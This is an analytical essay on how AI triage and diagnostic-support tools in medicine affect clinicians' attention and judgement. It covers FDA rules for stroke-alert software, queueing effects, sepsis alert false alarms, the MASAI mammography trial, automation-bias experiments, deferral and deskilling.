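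Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which explains how the ContaCT software works. After a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries, the hospital's system automatically sends ContaCT a copy. The software sets aside scans it can't analyse, such as those with missing slices. In the rest, it finds the large arteries and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the software sends a message to a neurovascular specialist's phone, recommending a review and linking to a compressed preview. The specialist gets no probability or diagnosis, and must view the full-quality images on a workstation and talk to the treating doctor before making any decision about care.

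Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the original scan as usual. Without ContaCT, the specialist would normally hear about a clot only after the radiologist reached the scan, recognised the clot and telephoned. ContaCT can alert the specialist sooner but doesn't replace the radiologist's reading or call, and the FDA's argument that it is safe depends on this. After a false alarm, the specialist loses a little time looking at the images. If the software misses a clot, it sends no message, and the radiologist finds the clot when they would have anyway. The FDA therefore concluded that a miss carries "no risk compared to standard of care".

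Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans, about half of which showed a blocked artery. The software had a sensitivity of 87.8 per cent and a specificity of 89.6 per cent. Its message came an average of 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes for the radiologist's call. That comparison covers only 44 patients, because radiologists had recorded the time of their call for only 85 scans, and 44 of those showed clots that the software had also found. The FDA acknowledged that this might bias the result but thought the gap was too large for bias to explain, which seems reasonable. However, the test did not measure how soon a specialist would open the message or how much sooner a patient would be treated.

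The FDA later wrote the product's limits into section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations, which covers every product of this type. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), triage software may notify a list of clinicians that urgent images are waiting, but it does not mark or highlight a place in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. It runs in parallel with the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". A product that circled the suspected clot would therefore fall outside this class. The FDA has a separate class for image analysers, which direct a clinician's attention to parts of an image.

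Narrow claims also reduce the evidence a manufacturer needs. It must show that the triage is effective, for example that clinicians get to the prioritised images sooner. It must also report how accurate the algorithm is on its own and warn of situations where it may fail. Viz.ai did not study whether its software made doctors' readings better or worse, reasoning that the software's only diagnostic output was the notification.

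### Where the saved minutes come from

Some triage products move flagged scans up the radiologist's reading list, with or without also sending a message. Patients whose scans are flagged then wait less, while the patients they move ahead of wait longer.

Suppose ten scans are waiting for one radiologist, who spends 15 minutes on each. The eighth patient would wait 105 minutes for the radiologist to start. If the software moves that scan to the front, the radiologist reads it immediately and the seven patients who were ahead each wait 15 minutes longer, so the total wait is unchanged. Now suppose the third scan shows a blocked artery that the software has missed. That patient waits 45 minutes instead of 30, or 75 minutes if the software also moves the ninth and tenth scans to the front.

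Such delays can matter. According to a poster by FDA researchers, which draws on earlier stroke research, 3.9 per cent of patients with a blocked large artery have less disability for every 15 minutes saved. Reordering the list is worthwhile only if the minutes matter more to the flagged patients than to the patients they overtake. This is often true, but it is a judgement about whose time matters more, and nobody reconsiders it for the ten people in the queue.

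How much the reading order matters depends on how busy the radiologist is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues, all on the FDA's staff at the time, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). In one scenario, a single radiologist takes an average of ten minutes per scan, 10 per cent of the scans show the target disease, and the software has 95 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity. Flagged scans interrupt whatever the radiologist is reading.

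For their simplest model, the standard formula for the average wait without software is the reading time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the proportion of the time that the radiologist is busy. At 80 per cent, this is:

10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 minutes

The software flags 9.5 per cent of all scans correctly and 9.9 per cent wrongly, or 19.4 per cent in total. The flagged scans take up only 0.8 × 0.194, or about 15.5 per cent, of the radiologist's time. They wait only for each other, so their average wait is:

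10 × 0.155/0.845 = 1.8 minutes

As in the ten-scan queue, the average wait across all patients stays at 40 minutes, so the unflagged patients wait about 49 minutes. Of every 20 patients with the disease, 19 wait about two minutes instead of 40, and the one the software misses waits nine minutes longer than without it.

The average saving across all patients with the disease is about 36 minutes. Thompson and colleagues report about an hour for this scenario, which looks too high because the average saving can't exceed the average original wait. As they found, though, triage software saves far more time in a busy, short-staffed department than in a quiet one. When the radiologist is busy only 30 per cent of the time, the average wait without the software is about four minutes, so the software can't shorten or lengthen anyone's wait by much.

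The calculation covers one device and one disease. By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices, most of them for a single condition, and hospitals had begun to run several together. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, simulates departments that use several devices and finds that the devices greatly shorten waits for the conditions they target but can substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent conditions. A patient with bleeding around the brain, in a hospital whose only device looks for clots, is in the same position as a patient the software missed. The model treats a disease with no device as if it had a device that called every scan negative.

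A hospital with several devices also has to choose how to combine them, and there is no common standard. It can treat all flagged scans alike and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank the diseases and, for example, read suspected clots before suspected bleeds. Mastrianni and colleagues find that ranking the diseases generally saves more time for patients with the top-ranked condition, but patients with other time-sensitive conditions wait longer.

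The FDA knew from the start that moving some patients up could delay others. Its 2018 summary called this risk minor. That judgement was fair for ContaCT, which messaged a specialist and left the radiologist's list alone, but it is less convincing for software that reorders a crowded list. The 2020 classification lists "deprioritization" of other patients' images as a risk to health, to be controlled through testing and labelling.

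### When no message arrives

The FDA's argument about missed clots depends on clinicians treating an unflagged scan as they would have before the hospital had the software. Four years after authorising ContaCT, the agency had reason to doubt that they do. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), an FDA letter to health care providers about stroke triage products as a group, cites information from everyday use suggesting that some providers did not know the products were only for prioritising scans. The FDA warned that an unflagged scan may still show a blocked artery, that some products are not designed to check every artery in the brain, and that relying on them for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death. The letter does not report how often clinicians had relied on them in this way, so it is better evidence that the harm is possible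 than that it is common.

The absence of an alert carries information, although the manufacturer does not offer it as a prediction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot blocking an artery, and a program performs as ContaCT did in its test. It flags 88 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 94 of the other 900. Of the roughly 818 scans left unflagged, 12 show a clot, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of a clot from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. A tired doctor in the middle of the night may understandably rely on this, but for a patient with stroke symptoms, 1.5 per cent is still far too high to skip reading the scan.

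Clinicians can rely on the software in this way without breaking any rule. A radiologist may still open every scan but spend less time on the unflagged ones. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, although here the radiologist is responding to the absence of a flag.

### Sepsis alerts and false alarms

In stroke triage, a radiologist eventually reads every scan, but hospital wards usually have no point at which someone must check each patient for sepsis. Nurses and doctors watch for it among many other duties, so a sepsis alert has more influence over who gets checked.

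The best-known sepsis alert comes from Epic, which supplies electronic health records. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's original model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Much of the gap came from how each side defined the start of sepsis. Epic had used the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the outcome partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions, as in the childhood sepsis records. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

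The study covered a single academic hospital, as 2 Minute Medicine's *External validation shows Epic sepsis model is a poor predictor of sepsis* notes, but more than half of American hospitals used the tool. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A reliable warning would be particularly useful in those hospitals.

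Epic has since released a new model that hospitals can adapt to their own patients. Vaidya quotes an Epic spokesperson responding to a critical meta-analysis of the company's tools. The spokesperson said that most of the studies it covered concerned first-generation models, and that four health systems had independently validated the current sepsis model, with results published in 2026. This matches a study by Wong and colleagues, who tested a new sepsis model prospectively at four major American health systems. They found that the model was better at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, but its performance still varied greatly between institutions, few of its alerts were correct, and the alerts placed a heavy burden on staff.

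A better sepsis model can still produce mostly false alarms because few of the patients it monitors have sepsis. If 2 per cent of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would correctly flag 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
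| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14 per cent, are correct. If the model caught all 20 cases at the same specificity, that share would rise only to 17 per cent, because the 980 people without sepsis would still trigger 98 false alerts. For half the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98.4 per cent.

The alerts can still be useful. By the reasoning behind the treatment threshold, they do more good than harm as long as the harm of a needless check is less than about a sixth (16/98) of the benefit of a justified one. If the check takes a nurse two minutes and early antibiotics might save a life, six false alarms for each real case are acceptable. That many false alarms are much harder to justify if doctors respond to every alert with antibiotics and a panel of blood tests.

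The calculation also leaves out the effect of each alert on how staff respond to later ones. When alerts are frequent and usually wrong, clinicians tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is called *alert fatigue*. If the staff in the example act on only half the alerts, and can't tell in advance which are correct, the system leads to prompt treatment for 8 of the 20 patients instead of 16, as if its sensitivity were 40 per cent rather than 80. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases, so whoever sets it decides how to divide the staff's attention between the patients who trigger alerts and everyone else on the ward.

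In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model from Duke University's health system, in the emergency departments of a community hospital group. Bhargava and colleagues developed and prospectively tested the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which they describe as the first FDA-authorised AI software for identifying sepsis risk. Epic's original model had therefore spread through American hospitals without such authorisation.

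Studies like these mainly test whether a score predicts sepsis. The benefit to patients also depends on whether anyone responds to the alert and what staff would have done without it.

### One reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which mammograms needed two readers. It is the most direct test so far of what happens when a ranking changes how much human attention a person gets.

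*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each lower-risk mammogram, and two read each one with a higher score. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings in the images for the radiologists.

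The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. If the second reader had been catching cancers that the software and a single reader missed, this rate should have been higher in the AI group. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88.

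ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a fall of 35 per cent or a rise of 18. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

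The evidence on detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the software did not find more cancers by recalling more healthy women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the same trial, which found that AI increased the number of cancers detected at screening by 29 per cent and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Double reading takes about 200 readings for every 100 women, so a 44 per cent cut leaves about 112, which would mean that nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had a single reader.

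It is less clear how much the extra detection helped. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Combined with the sensitivities, they imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group. The AI group therefore had around 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, when treatment could have been harder, and a few might never have caused trouble. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless.

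The trial's results also don't separate the effect of using the risk score to drop the second reader from the effect of marking the images. Dropping the reader may have reduced detections, and the marks may have more than made up for the loss. MASAI is therefore not evidence that a screening programme can safely use the risk score to drop a reader without giving the remaining reader the marks.

For a woman with a low score, the software's output determined whether a second radiologist would look at her mammogram. No clinician considered her case and concluded that one reader was enough. The software made this decision about her care, using a rule that the trial's designers had chosen. The trial suggests that the rule was good, at least on average and with the marks. A ranking that acts as a decision can therefore still be worth using, but the programme needs the kind of evidence it would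 want before changing any other part of a woman's care.

### When a ranking amounts to a decision

The view that ranking is merely administrative has a reasonable defence. Scans have to be read in some order, and reading them as they arrive takes no account of who is sickest. The ranking software does not choose a treatment, and a radiologist can open any scan at any time. On this view, a hospital that uses the software replaces an arbitrary order with a better-informed one and gives up nothing.

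This is true but incomplete. It explains why triage software can be worth having, but whether the software has made a decision about a patient depends on what care that patient would have received without it. If an unflagged patient still gets the same examination, at nearly the same time and with the same attention, the software has made no decision about that patient. A stroke alert in a quiet department comes close to this.

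A ranking amounts to a decision when it removes a human review, as the risk score did in MASAI. Even if every patient still gets the same reviews, it amounts to a decision when staff attention is so scarce that prioritizing flagged patients leaves others worse off, as with the long reading list or the overworked ward. The same is true when staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, because they are then in effect using the software to rule out disease, which its manufacturer never claimed it could do. The last two conditions depend on the hospital rather than the code, so a product that stays out of the decision on a well-staffed weekday can become part of it on a Sunday night.

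The rules for the triage class deal with these conditions unevenly. Under section 892.2080, the software may not take a case out of the queue, so a person still looks at every case. A product that signed off normal scans without a reader would need a different authorisation. The FDA addresses delays to other patients through testing and labels, but a manufacturer cannot know how busy each customer will be, and it has even less control over how staff interpret the absence of an alert.

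A hospital can check some of this itself by recording how long unflagged patients wait before and after it installs the software, and how many of them turn out to have the disease. It is harder to find out whether radiologists now read unflagged scans less carefully, because a quick reading can produce the same report as a careful one.

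## Does a clinician who has the last word really decide?

A radiologist who only glances at an unflagged scan, or accepts a program's suggestion without checking it, still signs the report. Every assistive system, whose output a clinician must interpret before it affects the patient, relies on the assumption that clinicians who can overrule the software will do so when it is wrong. Hospital records are a poor test of that assumption because they seldom show what the clinician would have concluded alone. Researchers therefore give clinicians cases with known answers and often deliberately put errors into the advice.

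### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

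| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital could not have told from those cases how differently they would handle errors. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

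This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and the published comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded those 12 without a suggestion.

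An eye-tracking study suggests how the errors arise. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. A radiologist who spends less time looking at a case has less evidence for overruling the AI.

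Experience may protect people from automation bias better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune.

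In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked on hospital wards in 13 American states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had contributed. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3.

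The harm from the biased model was therefore about four times the benefit from the standard one. If a model behaved like the biased version for a proportion q of a hospital's patients and like the standard version for the rest, it would improve accuracy overall only if:

2.9 × (1 − q) > 11.3 × q

This holds when q is below about 20 per cent. A model with a rare fault can still be worth having, but the clinicians' right to overrule it would do little for the patients the fault affects.

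Doctors trained to be critical of AI might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations were error-free, and the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases.

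Doctors given AI advice without errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The training course clearly didn't remove automation bias, but it may have reduced it, which the trial couldn't test because it had no group of untrained doctors. There was also no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between bad advice and good advice. The harm from bad advice compared with no advice may be smaller.

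### Showing reasons and showing doubt

One common proposal is to show clinicians why the software reached its conclusion, so they can spot a bad reason. American device law relies on a similar idea when it exempts some software whose recommendations a professional can independently review. In the 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues showed about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, image-based explanations along with the model's predictions. With the biased model, accuracy was 9.1 points below the unaided level for clinicians who saw explanations and 11.3 points below for those who didn't.

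The estimated benefit of the explanations was 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may not have helped at all, and even a benefit at the top of that range would not have offset the harm. The experiment is evidence against one kind of explanation. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have much to do to explain a model's decisions in ways clinicians can understand.

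Language models produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can sometimes check against the case. In a later trial, a model's explanation listed a fever, and one doctor objected because the patient's recorded temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). The error was easy to catch because the case included the temperature. Fluent prose could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

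In an interview with RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. There is now some randomised evidence for showing users how reliable an output is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

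This is a better result than the explanations achieved, but the trial can't show which part of the display helped. It is also unclear whether a physician who distrusts ChatGPT because three other models gave it a red light is exercising judgement or just following the other models. The method would also fail when all the models make the same mistake, and errors that researchers plant are probably easier for other models to detect than errors the models share.

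### Whose judgement comes first

Another remedy is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the machine's, so that its answer can't shape their first impression. Psychologists call the influence of an early suggestion *anchoring*. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed up with a trial that compared clinicians who made their own diagnosis first with clinicians who saw the machine's first.

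Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the way doctors and the model worked together was at fault. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its views with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. Their initial answers also served as the comparison without AI.

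Physicians scored 75 per cent on average without AI, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it went first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

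This result is weak evidence against recording one's own judgement first, because the model was usually right. It scored 87 per cent on its own, so a physician who copied it would have done well. Recording a judgement first is a precaution against bad advice, and the trial contained too little bad advice for it to show much benefit. A fair test would compare the two orders on cases where the AI is wrong.

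Recording the first answer also let Everett and colleagues count the cases in which the AI changed the score for diagnosis and next steps. The score rose in 52 and fell in 12. A hospital that stores only the final decision cannot make this count, so it won't know how often its software leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Doctors who give their own answer first won't necessarily defend it. In the second-opinion group, 14 physicians asked the model nothing after it gave its analysis, and all 14 changed their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why trainee radiologists changed theirs. When they changed a mammogram's category, they said about as often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main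 reason was trust in the AI. An AI that agrees with a doctor can therefore make the doctor more confident in a reading without prompting a second look at the image.

The model can also anchor on the doctor's answers. In the second-opinion group, physicians gave their own answers to the model, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answers didn't reliably prevent this. The doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation when the model is partly repeating the doctor's own answers.

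The obvious fix is strictly parallel reading, in which neither the doctor nor the model sees the other's answer until both have finished. Everett and colleagues aimed for this but didn't achieve it in the second-opinion group, so their trial can't show how well it works. Parallel reading is easy to build, since the software only has to run before anyone types in a diagnosis. Its main advantage is that agreement is informative, because neither answer influenced the other. Someone still has to settle disagreements, though, and the doctor then sees the model's answer, so automation bias can return.

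### Withholding doubtful outputs

If clinicians follow wrong outputs, the system could withhold its least reliable ones and pass those cases to a person, which is called *selective prediction* or *deferral*. Researchers have mostly evaluated this by simulation. They collect answers from clinicians and from a model separately, then calculate how well the two would do together if the clinicians handled the withheld cases. The calculation assumes that clinicians who know the system has abstained behave the same way as clinicians who have no system.

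Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The 45 cases, based on real patients, again involved acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have one, several or none of these conditions.

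Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's scores and 134 to see a version that withheld some. They used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so that they could study the clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of any deferral algorithm. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10 per cent of those 28 were correct. In place of each withheld score, the clinician read that "the model defers to you". Between the cases without AI and those with it, clinicians in this group had to confirm that deferral meant the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

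For the decisions affected by those 28 predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions got rid of nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians left out 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed when the system withheld its prediction, compared with 31 without AI. Most of the predictions withheld for patients who needed treatment would have wrongly indicated that the condition was unlikely. Clinicians therefore missed about as many treatments when told that the model was deferring as when told, wrongly, that the patient probably didn't have the condition.

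Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no", despite the check on their understanding. Alternatively, conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than those without one. The first explanation resembles the problem with stroke alerts, where a doctor may treat the absence of a message as reassurance.

The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62 versus 55 per cent) was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could explain some of the extra omissions in both groups. Clinicians who had never used decision support at work missed treatment more often after a deferral than without AI, by 13 percentage points, compared with only 2 points for those who had used it. This is weak evidence that training would help, because the experienced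 users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

Even so, the experiment favours withholding a prediction that is probably wrong over showing it, because withholding led to less unnecessary treatment and about the same number of omissions. But it doesn't support the idea that clinicians decide after a deferral as they would have without the software. This matters a good deal in respiratory failure because a patient who misses a needed antibiotic may suffer more than one who gets an unnecessary one. The researchers could also tell which predictions to withhold because they had the correct answers, which a hospital's software lacks.

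### The case for dividing the work

Some of these trials give reason to doubt that a clinician should review every output. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone did better than the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues narrowed the gap until it was no longer statistically significant, but their physicians still didn't outperform the model. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. In that study, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases. On a 100-point scale, they averaged 53 unaided, 61 with a tool that retrieved reference material and 66 with the researchers' AI system. The system's own plans for the same cases scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it.

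Giving a competent clinician the last word over an AI can make the result worse. Suppose the clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, both are wrong in 2, and they disagree in 26. The AI is right in 18 of those disagreements and the clinician's first answer in 8. A clinician who always follows the AI gets 90 cases right, the same as the AI alone, while one who always keeps their own answer gets 80. To beat the AI, the clinician has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

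If clinicians resolved every disagreement correctly, joint review would produce 98 correct answers, so it could help a lot. But the experiments with wrong advice suggest that clinicians are often poor at judging when to overrule the AI. Some researchers conclude that clinicians and AI should divide the cases between them. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared physicians with an AI model on chest X-rays that might show acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was often more accurate on X-rays that physicians were unsure about, and physicians were more accurate when the model's output was uncertain. In the best strategy, the model read every X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians, which outperformed both physicians alone and the model alone. Jia and colleagues use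 similar reasoning when they propose letting an algorithm act alone on patients who meet set criteria.

Suppose an AI is confident in 70 of 100 cases and gets 96 per cent of them right, while a doctor would get 85 per cent right. In the other 30, the AI gets 60 per cent right and the doctor 75 per cent. The AI alone would be correct in about 85 cases and the doctor alone in 82. If the AI decides the 70 cases and the doctor decides the other 30, about 90 are correct.

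The finding on deferral weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Jabbour and colleagues list the X-ray study among those that assumed doctors would handle deferred cases as if no AI were involved. If knowing about the deferral lowered the doctor's accuracy on the 30 hard cases by 7 points, as it may have in their experiment, the total would fall to about 88, still higher than for the doctor or the AI alone. Jabbour and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, on a conservation task that didn't involve clinicians, in which deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Participants in that experiment saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so deferring a whole case may cause less confusion than leaving gaps in a list of scores.

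A stronger objection is that the comparison favors the AI. In most of these trials, a person had already taken the history, examined the patient, chosen the tests and written a tidy summary. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial skipped these parts of diagnosis, and that language models may have an advantage on written cases because their training data contain many similar ones. In the lung cancer study, the developers tested their own system, and the score measured how many of an expert panel's requirements a written plan met. A busy doctor could lose points for not writing down a precaution that any colleague would take for granted, and still carry it out.

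Dividing the cases also means that nobody looks for the AI's confident mistakes, which occur in about three of every 100 patients in the example. A reviewer who follows the AI would miss them too, so the loss depends on how many a real reviewer would catch. A hospital could measure that by inserting known errors into a sample of cases. The argument is strongest for questions of fact, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease, and much weaker for choosing a treatment, which also depends on what the patient wants.

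### What happens after months of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but a hospital may use the same software for years. Over that time, doctors may learn which outputs to distrust, or stop checking altogether. They may also lose some of the skill they need to notice errors, a loss researchers call *deskilling*.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour after repeated use. They define four effects that a trial could measure at a given time:

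- The *immediate effect* compares clinicians who receive AI help for the first time with clinicians who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares clinicians who have had AI help all along with those who are receiving it for the first time.
- The *global effect* compares clinicians who have always had AI help with those who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
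- The *skilling effect* compares clinicians who have just lost AI help after using it with those who never had it.

Suppose doctors are right 75 per cent of the time before they have ever used an AI tool and 82 per cent of the time when they first use it. After six months of use, they are right 79 per cent of the time with the tool and 71 per cent without it. The immediate effect is 7 points, habituation reduces it by 3, and the global effect is 4. The skilling effect, the change in unaided accuracy, is −4 points. A study limited to a single session would measure only the 7-point gain.

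A longer trial can also mislead if it switches the tool on and off for different patients of the same doctor, because the patients without AI then see a doctor whose unaided skill has already declined. In this example, such a trial could report a gain of up to 8 points (79 versus 71), even though doctors with the tool are only 4 points better than if they had never used it.

The most discussed evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scimex, a science news service. After AI was introduced, they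 used it in some procedures but not in others. The researchers compared the later procedures done without AI with procedures from before its introduction.

The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the introduction (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex.

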